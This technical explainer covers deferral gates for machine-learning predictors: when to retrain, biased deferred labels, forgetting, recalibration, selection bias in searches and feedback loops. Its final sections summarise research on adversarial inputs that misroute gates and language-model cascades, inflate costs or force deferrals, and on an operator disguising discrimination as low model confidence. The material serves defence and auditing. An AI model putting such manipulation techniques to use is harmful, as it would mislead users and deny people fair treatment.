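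The cost $C$ includes computing time, staff time and any reference calls for a new calibration set. It doesn't include the labels from deferred inputs, because the system already has them. Ten hours of training takes as much computing time as 30 reference calls of 20 minutes each on the same computer. One DFT calculation took roughly 20 minutes for a mineral-like crystal that Henkes's team also simulated, which helps explain why atomistic programs can retrain after almost every label. A hospital that has to validate each new version of a classifier can't retrain that often.

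The deferral rates before and after retraining have to come from gates with the same error limit. Otherwise, developers could loosen the threshold and mistake the resulting drop in deferrals for a benefit of retraining.

Retraining may also prevent errors. If $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the whole system's error rates before and after, and an error costs as much as $v$ reference calls, the rule becomes

$$M\left[(d_0-d_1)+v\,(e_0-e_1)\right] > C.$$

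In the earlier example for Chow's rule, an error cost 100 and a call cost 5, so $v = 20$. If retraining also lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the break-even point falls from 100,000 inputs to 50,000.

### Published rules for when to retrain

The simplest policies are to retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a statistical test detects a change in the data. Neither depends on whether the change affects the questions the model has to answer. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, retraining the model won't help those customers much.

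Their method, CARA, estimates how much an old model costs on current queries. For a query $q$ and a batch $D$ of recent labelled examples, the estimate is

$$\psi(q) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\text{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(f(x),y).$$

CARA gives more weight to errors on examples that are similar to the query. It then subtracts the weighted error calculated on the model's training data, so that queries that were always hard don't trigger retraining. The staleness cost is the sum of these differences over all current queries. One version of CARA retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when its running total does, and a third at regular intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest overall cost on past data.

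On three real data sets, the threshold version's total cost was 6% to 26% above that of the best schedule in hindsight. A rule with nothing to tune, which retrains when the staleness cost of one batch exceeds the cost of retraining, was 9% to 26% above the best schedule. Two standard tests for changes in the data had total costs 57% to 286% above it. The paper also claims better accuracy than the standard tests on real data, but averaged over the retraining costs tested, the threshold version's accuracy at best equalled theirs.

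Unlike CARA, which reacts to past errors, the method in *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) forecasts future ones. It uses a simple regression on past results to predict the future error rates of the current model and of models that the developers might train later. In each period, it makes a pessimistic estimate (the 95th percentile) of the total remaining cost with and without retraining, and retrains if doing so gives the lower estimate.

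They express the price of retraining as

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of an error}\times\text{predictions per period}}.$$

If there are $T$ periods ahead, and consecutive versions of the model never differ by more than $L$ in error rate on the same data, their analysis advises against any retraining when

$$T-\sqrt{\alpha/L} < 1.$$

With eight periods and a difference of at most 1 percentage point, this means never retraining if $\alpha$ exceeds 0.49, which is equivalent to 4,900 errors at 10,000 predictions per period. The paper also presents $T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$ as a general limit on the number of retrainings, but this limit fails when $\alpha$ is very small. If every new version lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point and $\alpha$ is 0.005, retraining in all eight periods is best, while the formula gives a maximum of seven.

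The forecasting method had the lowest combined cost on six of seven data sets and came second to CARA on the other, though some of its leads were tiny. On electricity prices, it retrained 0.1 times on average when the cost assigned to retraining was high and 2.5 times when it was low. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 0 and 5.6 times respectively, so the method adjusted in the right direction but not enough.

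Both methods assume that a new batch of labelled data arrives in every period. Labels for deferred inputs alone don't meet this condition, but a system can meet it by also auditing a random share of its traffic. The designer should then replace the error rate in either method with a loss for the whole system, including its reference calls.

### How many new measurements a predictor needs

The break-even rule requires an estimate of how much a given number of labels will help. In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhang (2026) studied this for laboratories that make tiny droplets or particles by pushing fluids through narrow channels. In a self-driving laboratory of this kind, a model proposes the flow rates and chemicals, an instrument measures the size of the droplets or particles, and the model learns from the measurement.

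Zhang replayed six public tables of past results rather than running new experiments. Each replay trained the model on most of a table and then applied it to a group of results held out of training, such as those from a new device. There were 107 such groups. The program revealed a few measurements at a time and adapted the model by adding small decision trees. The model counted as usable once its error was at most 1.25 times the error predicted by cross-validation on the old data.

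| What was new | Groups | Usable within 20 measurements | Measurements that were enough for 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33 | 94% | 5 |
| Composition | 11 | 91% | 5 |
| Laboratory or literature source | 29 | 90% | 11 |
| Device | 30 | 40% | more than 20 |
| All groups, including four of other kinds | 107 | 76% | more than 20 |

Some of the difference between devices and chemistry comes from the target, which was 1.25 times the expected error. That error was typically 5.4% for the device groups in one large table but 25.6% for the chemistry groups, so the target was much stricter for the devices.

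The chemistry result is also less secure than it looks. Under Zhang's protocol, no model should get credit for an error smaller than the variation between repeated measurements, but the analysis didn't apply this rule. Applying it reduces the share of usable chemistry groups from 94% to 27%, and the overall share from 76% to 55%. The estimate of the variation is uncertain, because two of the tables contain only three or four sets of repeats.

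The kind of change still helps in planning how many measurements to allow. Among the groups that became usable, a fixed budget of 20 measurements wasted 18.1 per group on average, while a budget based on the kind of change, learned from the other tables, wasted 4.9. Adding more detailed information to the rule improved it on the tables it was learned from, but not on new ones.

### Adapt, abandon or recalibrate

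Zhang also compared four ways to continue after two measurements. The task was to find conditions that gave a size within 10% of a target.

| Action | Average measurements needed |
|---|---|
| Keep adapting the old model | 3.31 |
| Switch to a model trained only on the new measurements | 3.71 |
| Use the old model unchanged | 3.91 |
| Recalibrate fully | 2.34, plus the price of recalibrating |

Full recalibration is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than about one measurement. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the recalibrated model had access to every result in the group, including those a real laboratory wouldn't have measured yet. The recalibrated model also did badly when conditions changed later. When Zhang shifted all the instrument's readings by 20%, it needed 5.8 to 7.3 measurements without further updates, while a model that kept adapting needed 3.4 to 3.5.

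With a recalibration penalty of 5, choosing the best action for each case would have saved about half a measurement. But with a penalty of either 5 or 10, no rule based on the two measurements did better than always adapting. The same was true with four measurements and harder targets.

Training a new model from scratch can make sense once more measurements are available, if the new situation is different enough from the old one. On one new device, a model trained from scratch on 20 measurements had an error of 15.4%, compared with 19.7% for the adapted model. For an unfamiliar surfactant (a soap-like additive), adapting the old model with just two measurements cut the error from 19.9% to 8.9%.

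These results can guide how many labels to collect, but they don't show how safe a gate would be. The simulated laboratory measured every condition the model proposed, so it never accepted an unchecked prediction.

### Deferred cases are a biased sample

A gate defers inputs because they are unusual or difficult, so their labels don't represent ordinary traffic. Suppose the gate accepts 80,000 scans and defers 20,000. If 2% of the accepted patients and 12% of the deferred ones have a disease, the overall rate is 4%. A classifier trained only on the deferred scans would learn from data in which the disease is three times as common as it is across all the scans, and would tend to predict it too often.

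Random audits can correct this. If the hospital audits 1% of the accepted scans, it gets 800 more labels, each representing 100 accepted scans. Weighting audited scans by 100 and deferred scans by 1 restores the original proportions. The large weights make the result sensitive to a few unusual audited scans, so a larger audit helps. The predictor's accepted answers can't replace the audit labels, because training on them would treat predictions as measurements.

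Retraining on deferred inputs can't correct confident mistakes that the gate accepts, and it can create new ones. After training on a few examples of an unfamiliar kind of input, a predictor may become confident before it becomes accurate. The gate then accepts its predictions on those inputs, so the reference no longer provides the labels that would have corrected them.

If many of the deferred scans are ambiguous, their labels will improve the predictor little. Developers can estimate the benefit of a full retraining by first training trial versions on a quarter and then half of the new labels, and checking whether the deferral rate on a random sample is still falling.

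### Losing old skills

A neural network that trains only on new examples can get worse at inputs it used to handle well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The new errors may be hard to notice. Suppose retraining cuts the error rate on the 20,000 deferred scans from 10% to 5% but raises it from 1% to 2.5% on the other 80,000. The predictor then makes 1,000 fewer errors on the deferred scans and 1,200 more on the rest. If the gate still accepts those 80,000, most of the new errors reach patients, whereas radiologists would have caught the errors that retraining removed.

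Henkes's team avoided this by continuing to train the existing networks on the complete data set after each addition. The final networks were as accurate as networks trained from scratch on the same data. Zhang's method also kept the old measurements but gave each one a tenth of the weight of a new one. Both approaches require developers to store the old data, and retraining takes longer as the data set grows. Before replacing a predictor, developers should compare both versions on a fixed set of ordinary inputs, with separate results for each important group.

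### A new threshold after each retraining

Retraining changes the scores used to decide deferral as well as the predictions. If several networks train on the same new data, their disagreement may halve while their shared errors stay the same. An input that used to score 0.16 would then score 0.08, below a deferral threshold of 0.10, and its prediction would be accepted even though it is no more accurate. A lower deferral rate after retraining is therefore not enough to show that the predictor has improved.

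The developers therefore have to choose the threshold again. A random audit of all traffic can supply the calibration inputs, as long as the developers keep some of its labels out of training. Auditing 1% of 100,000 inputs a month gives 1,000 labels. If 500 are kept for calibration and the gate accepts 80% of them, about 400 can be used to test a threshold. That is enough for a 1% error limit only if very few of them are violations.

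This makes constant retraining difficult for any system with a guaranteed error limit. A program like aims-PAX can update its networks after every label because it is used to collect data, and the developers test the result afterwards. A diagnostic system can instead train new versions in the background and release one only after calibrating it. The calibration calls count toward $C$, so retraining less often may reduce $C$ even when the training itself takes almost no compute.

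### Waiting for rare inputs

Retraining on deferred cases is slowest for rare inputs. At the rates in the earlier example, where they make up 0.1% of traffic and the gate flags 60% of them, collecting 500 examples takes

$$\frac{500}{0.001\times 0.6} \approx 830{,}000$$

inputs. At 100,000 inputs a month, this is more than eight months. A gate that flagged every rare input would still need 500,000, because most of the delay comes from how seldom they occur.

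Most deferred inputs in that example are common ones, so the developers may have to give the rare ones extra weight in training. By the time the gate has flagged 500 rare inputs, it will also have accepted about 330 other rare inputs, along with any errors the predictor made on them.

Developers who can create inputs don't have to wait for rare cases to turn up. Someone who simulates columns under load, for example, can run the reference at 500 loads close to the buckling point. A hospital can't create patients, but it can search old records or pool cases with other hospitals. Until the predictor has passed a test on enough of these rare cases, always sending the known rare states to the reference protects against errors in those states better than retraining does.

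## Inputs chosen by an optimiser, a feedback loop or an attacker

A calibration set or a random audit measures a gate's performance on inputs that arrive the same way as the tested ones. But some inputs depend on the predictor. An engineer may search for the alloy with the highest predicted strength, a simulation may start each step from its last prediction, and an attacker may design an input to get a particular decision from the gate. Errors that are rare among random inputs can then become common among the inputs that people act on.

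### How a search finds over-predictions

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate alloys, all with a true strength of 500 megapascals. The predictor's errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 megapascals. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 565, so if the engineer picks that alloy, it will be about 65 megapascals weaker than predicted. This happens even though the predictor is unbiased overall, because picking the highest prediction favours large upward errors.

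Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a limit on this effect. If the errors on $N$ candidates average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected over-prediction of the selected candidate is at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, this is about 5.3σ. Their proof also gives a tighter limit, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(N+1)}$. The last column of the table shows the actual average for equally good candidates with independent normal errors, as in the alloy example.

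| Candidates | Simple limit | Tighter limit | Equally good candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0σ | 2.2σ | 1.5σ |
| 100 | 4.3σ | 3.0σ | 2.5σ |
| 1,000 | 5.3σ | 3.7σ | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4σ | 5.3σ | 4.9σ |

The over-prediction is usually smaller when the candidates' true values differ, because a good candidate can rank first without a large error. It can exceed the limit if the predictor is systematically too optimistic in the region being searched. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, point out that a search for something better than the known designs usually has to move far from the training data, and that both the predictions and their uncertainty estimates become unreliable there. A gate that relies on those estimates may therefore fail in the same places as the predictor.

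High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose a search covers 1,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0, and the predictor is exactly right about all of them except one worthless candidate, which it rates at 1.1. The predictor's $R^2$, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, is 0.995, but the search still picks the worthless candidate because it has the highest predicted value.

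### From one error in 1,000 to most selections

If the predictor overestimates a share $p$ of all candidates by more than the tolerance, a random pool of $N$ candidates contains at least one of these errors with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the probability that a pool contains at least one overestimated candidate is 63%. If the overestimated candidates outrank all the others, the search selects one of them from 63% of pools, although the error rate measured on random inputs is only 0.1%.

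The worst case is a predictor that overestimates the candidates it ranks highest, because the search selects those. If it overestimates only candidates that still rank low, the search never selects them. Testing on random candidates can't distinguish these cases. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, two linear models built in the same way overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each model chose from pools of 1,000, the measured failure rate was 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

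A safety margin calibrated on random inputs can fail for the same reason. In one set of tests, the margin was set using 120 random candidates so that the true value would fall below the prediction minus the margin about 20% of the time. This happened for 12% to 23% of new random candidates, but for candidates selected from pools of 100, the rate ranged from 0% to 99% across 16 set-ups.

Distance from the training data can warn of bad selections, but only for some kinds of predictor. Among 60 linear models, the distance from the ten top-ranked candidates to the nearest training examples identified the models whose selections usually failed, with an AUROC of 0.97. Among 60 models made of decision trees, the AUROC was 0.35, but this figure is uncertain because only seven of them usually failed. Ma and Zhao suggest that the linear models failed by extrapolating too far, while the tree models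 overestimated their top-ranked candidates for reasons unrelated to distance.

### Auditing the selected candidate

The remedy is to test the predictor on candidates selected in the same way as in real use:

1. Draw a new pool of candidates from the same source as the real search.
2. Use the predictor to select one.
3. Run the reference on the selected candidate only.
4. Repeat, and count how often the predictor overestimated the selected candidate by more than the tolerance.

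If a gate checks the selected candidate before anyone uses it, the relevant error rate is the rate among selections the gate accepts. An optimiser that improves a design in many small steps doesn't choose from a fixed pool of candidates, so one complete search should count as one audit.

If 230 audits of selected candidates find no failures, we can be 90% confident that at most 1% of selected candidates fail. Establishing the same limit from random samples, when candidates are selected from pools of 1,000, would require showing that the predictor overestimates at most about 0.001% of all candidates. That would take about 230,000 reference calls without a failure.

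The audit can also set a floor for later selections. In Ma and Zhao's version, the designer measures 120 selected candidates and uses the 12th-lowest true value as the floor. With at least 95% confidence, no more than 20% of later selections will fall below it. This bound is cautious, and an exact binomial calculation lowers it to about 15%. In the 16 set-ups where the random margin failed up to 99% of the time, 4% to 15% of selections fell below the audited floor.

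A floor doesn't show whether the search missed a much better candidate, and testing for that takes many more reference calls. With Ma and Zhao's method, limiting such misses to 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 5,990 calls for pools of 100 candidates. They prove that the number of calls must grow in proportion to the pool size under any audit design. A floor is therefore more practical when any sufficiently good candidate will do.

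Like other calibration results, the audit is no longer valid once developers retrain the predictor or change the source of candidates. In one test, Ma and Zhao mixed in more weak candidates. When the new distribution differed from the old one by 39%, up to 27% of selections fell below the old floor. A new audit of 120 calls brought the failure rate back under 20% in all 48 cases.

### Predictions may propose but not certify

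Ma and Zhao also propose that a search may use predictions to choose which candidate to try next, and even as training data. Under their rule, only reference results may count as evidence for a final claim, such as which candidate is best or whether the search can stop. A bad predictor can then waste reference calls, but the chance of a false claim stays within the chosen limit.

The rule prevents a predictor from confirming its own mistakes. Suppose two designs have true values of 0 and 10, but the predictor rates them at 10 and 0. If a program repeatedly records these predictions as measurements, the averages stay at 10 and 0 while the calculated uncertainty shrinks with every entry. The program eventually selects the worse design with high confidence, without ever calling the reference.

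This example proves that treating predictions as measurements can fail completely, but not that it always does. The rule also allows predictions as evidence if reference results are used to calibrate their errors. A system with a gate can make the same mistake if its database stores accepted predictions and reference results without marking which is which.

The pair tested the rule on a search for good settings for a machine-learning model. When a well-trained predictor proposed candidates and the reference checked them, the search reached its target after 94 reference calls, compared with 204 for random proposals. A predictor trained only on the worse half of the settings slowed the search for most of its 340 calls, but the reported values were still correct. When the program used that predictor's scores without checking them, it reported 0.43 for a setting that actually scored 0.34.

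### Results from 432 trained predictors

Ma and Zhao trained 432 predictors on three tasks to find out which measure best predicts how well a search will do. Two tasks involved choosing settings for a learning algorithm, with 1,152 and 576 options. The third used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of 15,625 neural-network designs and their measured accuracies. The true value of every option was known, so they could calculate exactly how far each predictor's selection fell short of the best option in a pool of 100.

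They compared this loss with $R^2$ and with an audit statistic. Each audit round selects a candidate from one pool, draws another at random, and checks whether the random one is better by more than the tolerance. A round takes two reference calls. The table shows the strength of each measure's rank correlation with the loss, where 1 means the measure orders the predictors correctly.

| Task | Training data | Audit, large budget | Audit, 120 rounds | $R^2$ |
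|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,152 settings | worse half only | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings | representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings | worse half only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 15,625 networks | representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 15,625 networks | worse half only | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the large-budget results look better than they should, because with thousands of rounds the audit nearly measures the search's performance directly. The 120-round column is the fairer comparison, and the audit still does better than $R^2$ in every row there. $R^2$ was reasonably useful on the first task but poor on the neural networks.

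On NAS-Bench-201, the pair also counted the reference calls needed to find a network in the top 1%. Random draws take 100 calls on average. When the predictor picked the best of 100 candidates and the reference checked that one, 25.3% of the picks were in the top 1%, so finding one took about four calls. This 25-fold saving leaves out the 200 labels used for training and the 120 audit calls. With those included, the saving is 14-fold for a project that needs 100 designs and 6-fold for one that needs 25.

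Ma and Zhao's baseline drew networks at random, so they warn that a smarter search using only the reference might close part of the gap. The reference also checked every selected network, so the saving comes from better proposals and doesn't show that the check is unnecessary.

### When accepted predictions shape later inputs

In a simulation, each accepted prediction becomes part of the next input. Suppose every accepted step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most $L$ per step. After $T$ steps, starting from the true state, the total error is at most

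$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

A gate that limits the error per step to 0.01 gives very different results over 100 steps, depending on $L$:

| Effect on existing errors | $L$ | Largest total error |
|---|---|---|
| shrink by 10% per step | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| stay the same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| grow by 5% per step | 1.05 | 26.1 |

Errors in different directions partly cancel, so a typical run does better than this. But a threshold set on single steps doesn't limit the error of a whole run unless the designer also knows how errors grow.

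The run may also reach states missing from the training or calibration data, as happened with the ungated climate correction and perhaps with Proxima's fixed threshold.

A gate may fail to detect the drift. If a simulated atmosphere slowly becomes 2 degrees too warm, it may still resemble conditions in the training data, so a similarity gate accepts it. An error gate may correctly estimate that the next prediction is accurate for that atmosphere. Deferring to the reference doesn't remove the drift either, because the reference calculates the correct next step from an atmosphere that is already too warm.

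Restarting from a known true state removes the accumulated error. With 5% growth per step, restarting every 20 steps lowers the largest total error from 26.1 to 0.33. A weather forecast can approximate this by using new observations, but a free-running simulation has no true state to return to.

Developers can instead test whole runs and count each run as one example. If 45 complete runs finish without a violation, developers can say with 90% confidence that at most 5% of runs would fail. Ma and Zhao use the same idea to choose among several fixed control policies, counting each full real-world trial as one reference call. Their guarantee doesn't cover a policy that improves step by step, where one accepted error affects many later decisions, and they list this as an open problem.

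A search that works in rounds is a feedback loop too, since the predictions in one round determine where the next candidates come from. Fannjiang and Listgarten respond by retraining the predictor in every round on the same labelled data with new weights. Each training example gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{search}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)},$$

so examples that resemble the current candidates count more. This takes no new reference calls, but it leaves the predictor with less usable data as the search moves away. The effective number of examples is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the whole set is worth only about 39 equally weighted examples. When this number gets too small, the search needs new reference results or a limit on how far it can move, like the trust radius in Goswami's search for saddle points.

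### Attackers who want a wrong answer accepted

An attacker can try to make the gate accept a wrong answer or send an input to a source that handles it badly. An error limit calibrated on ordinary traffic does not protect against this, because the attacker can keep submitting the few inputs that the gate gets wrong.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, measured how much harm misrouting alone can do. Their system classified CIFAR-100 images by sending each one to a predictor or one of three simulated experts. In the tests, manipulation affected only the gate's choice and left the predictor's and experts' answers unchanged. The authors also trained a gate to resist such manipulation:

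| Images | Ordinary gate | Gate trained to resist |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 72.8% right | 67.0% right |
| altered to cause any misrouting | 17.2% right | 49.8% right |
| altered to reach the weakest expert | 13.4% right | 64.8% right |

The resistant gate loses 5.8 percentage points on ordinary images and gains 32.6 on images altered to cause any misrouting. If all errors are equally bad, it is better when more than about 15% of images are altered this way. The threshold is lower if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. In a test on house prices, both gates had an error of 0.17 on unaltered inputs. The worst attack raised the error to 0.41 for the ordinary gate and 0.18 for the resistant one.

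Language-model cascades have similar weaknesses. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) report attacks that reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised token costs by 148.9% and increased running time by up to 108.9%.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) describes a separate model that learns to distinguish normal questions from manipulated ones and blocks the manipulated ones before they reach the router, which is left unchanged. The model learns from examples of attacks, so its developers should test it on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. They also need to measure how many normal questions it blocks.

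### Attackers who force deferrals

Other attackers want to make the system slow or expensive. They can do this by sending enough inputs that the gate defers, even if none produces a wrong answer. Suppose a team of reviewers can handle 60 cases a day and normally receives 50. If an attacker adds 100 deferred inputs and the reviewers choose cases at random, they will reach only about 20 of the 50 genuine ones.

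If the operators loosen the threshold to clear the backlog, an attack that overloads the slow reference also makes the system less accurate. It is safer to limit how many deferrals each user can cause and to reserve some capacity for known users.

### Operators who use uncertainty as a pretext

The operator of a system can also abuse the gate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for that group, so the gate sends them into a long review that looks like caution but that many will abandon.

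An accuracy test won't reveal this manipulation, because the model's answers stay the same. In an experiment with loan data, the manipulation targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before and 91.8% after. Across five data sets, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy increased two- to threefold. Random audits of accepted answers can't detect the abuse either, because the affected people's cases are deferred.

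In the proposed defence, an outside auditor checks the model's calibration on a reference data set. If the model is correct on 94% of a group but reports much lower confidence, the auditor has reason to investigate. A cryptographic proof shows that the results come from the operator's model without revealing how the model works. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per example, or about seven minutes for 1,000 examples. For the larger image model, it took 333 seconds per example, or almost four days for 1,000.

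Poor calibration can also be accidental, so a failed check doesn't prove bad intent. An operator with bad intent could still pass if the reference data contain too few people from the targeted group. In the team's tests, detection became less reliable as they removed members of that group from the data. A random set of 1,000 loan applicants would include only about 22 members of the group, so the auditor needs a stratified sample that covers any group the operator might want to turn away.
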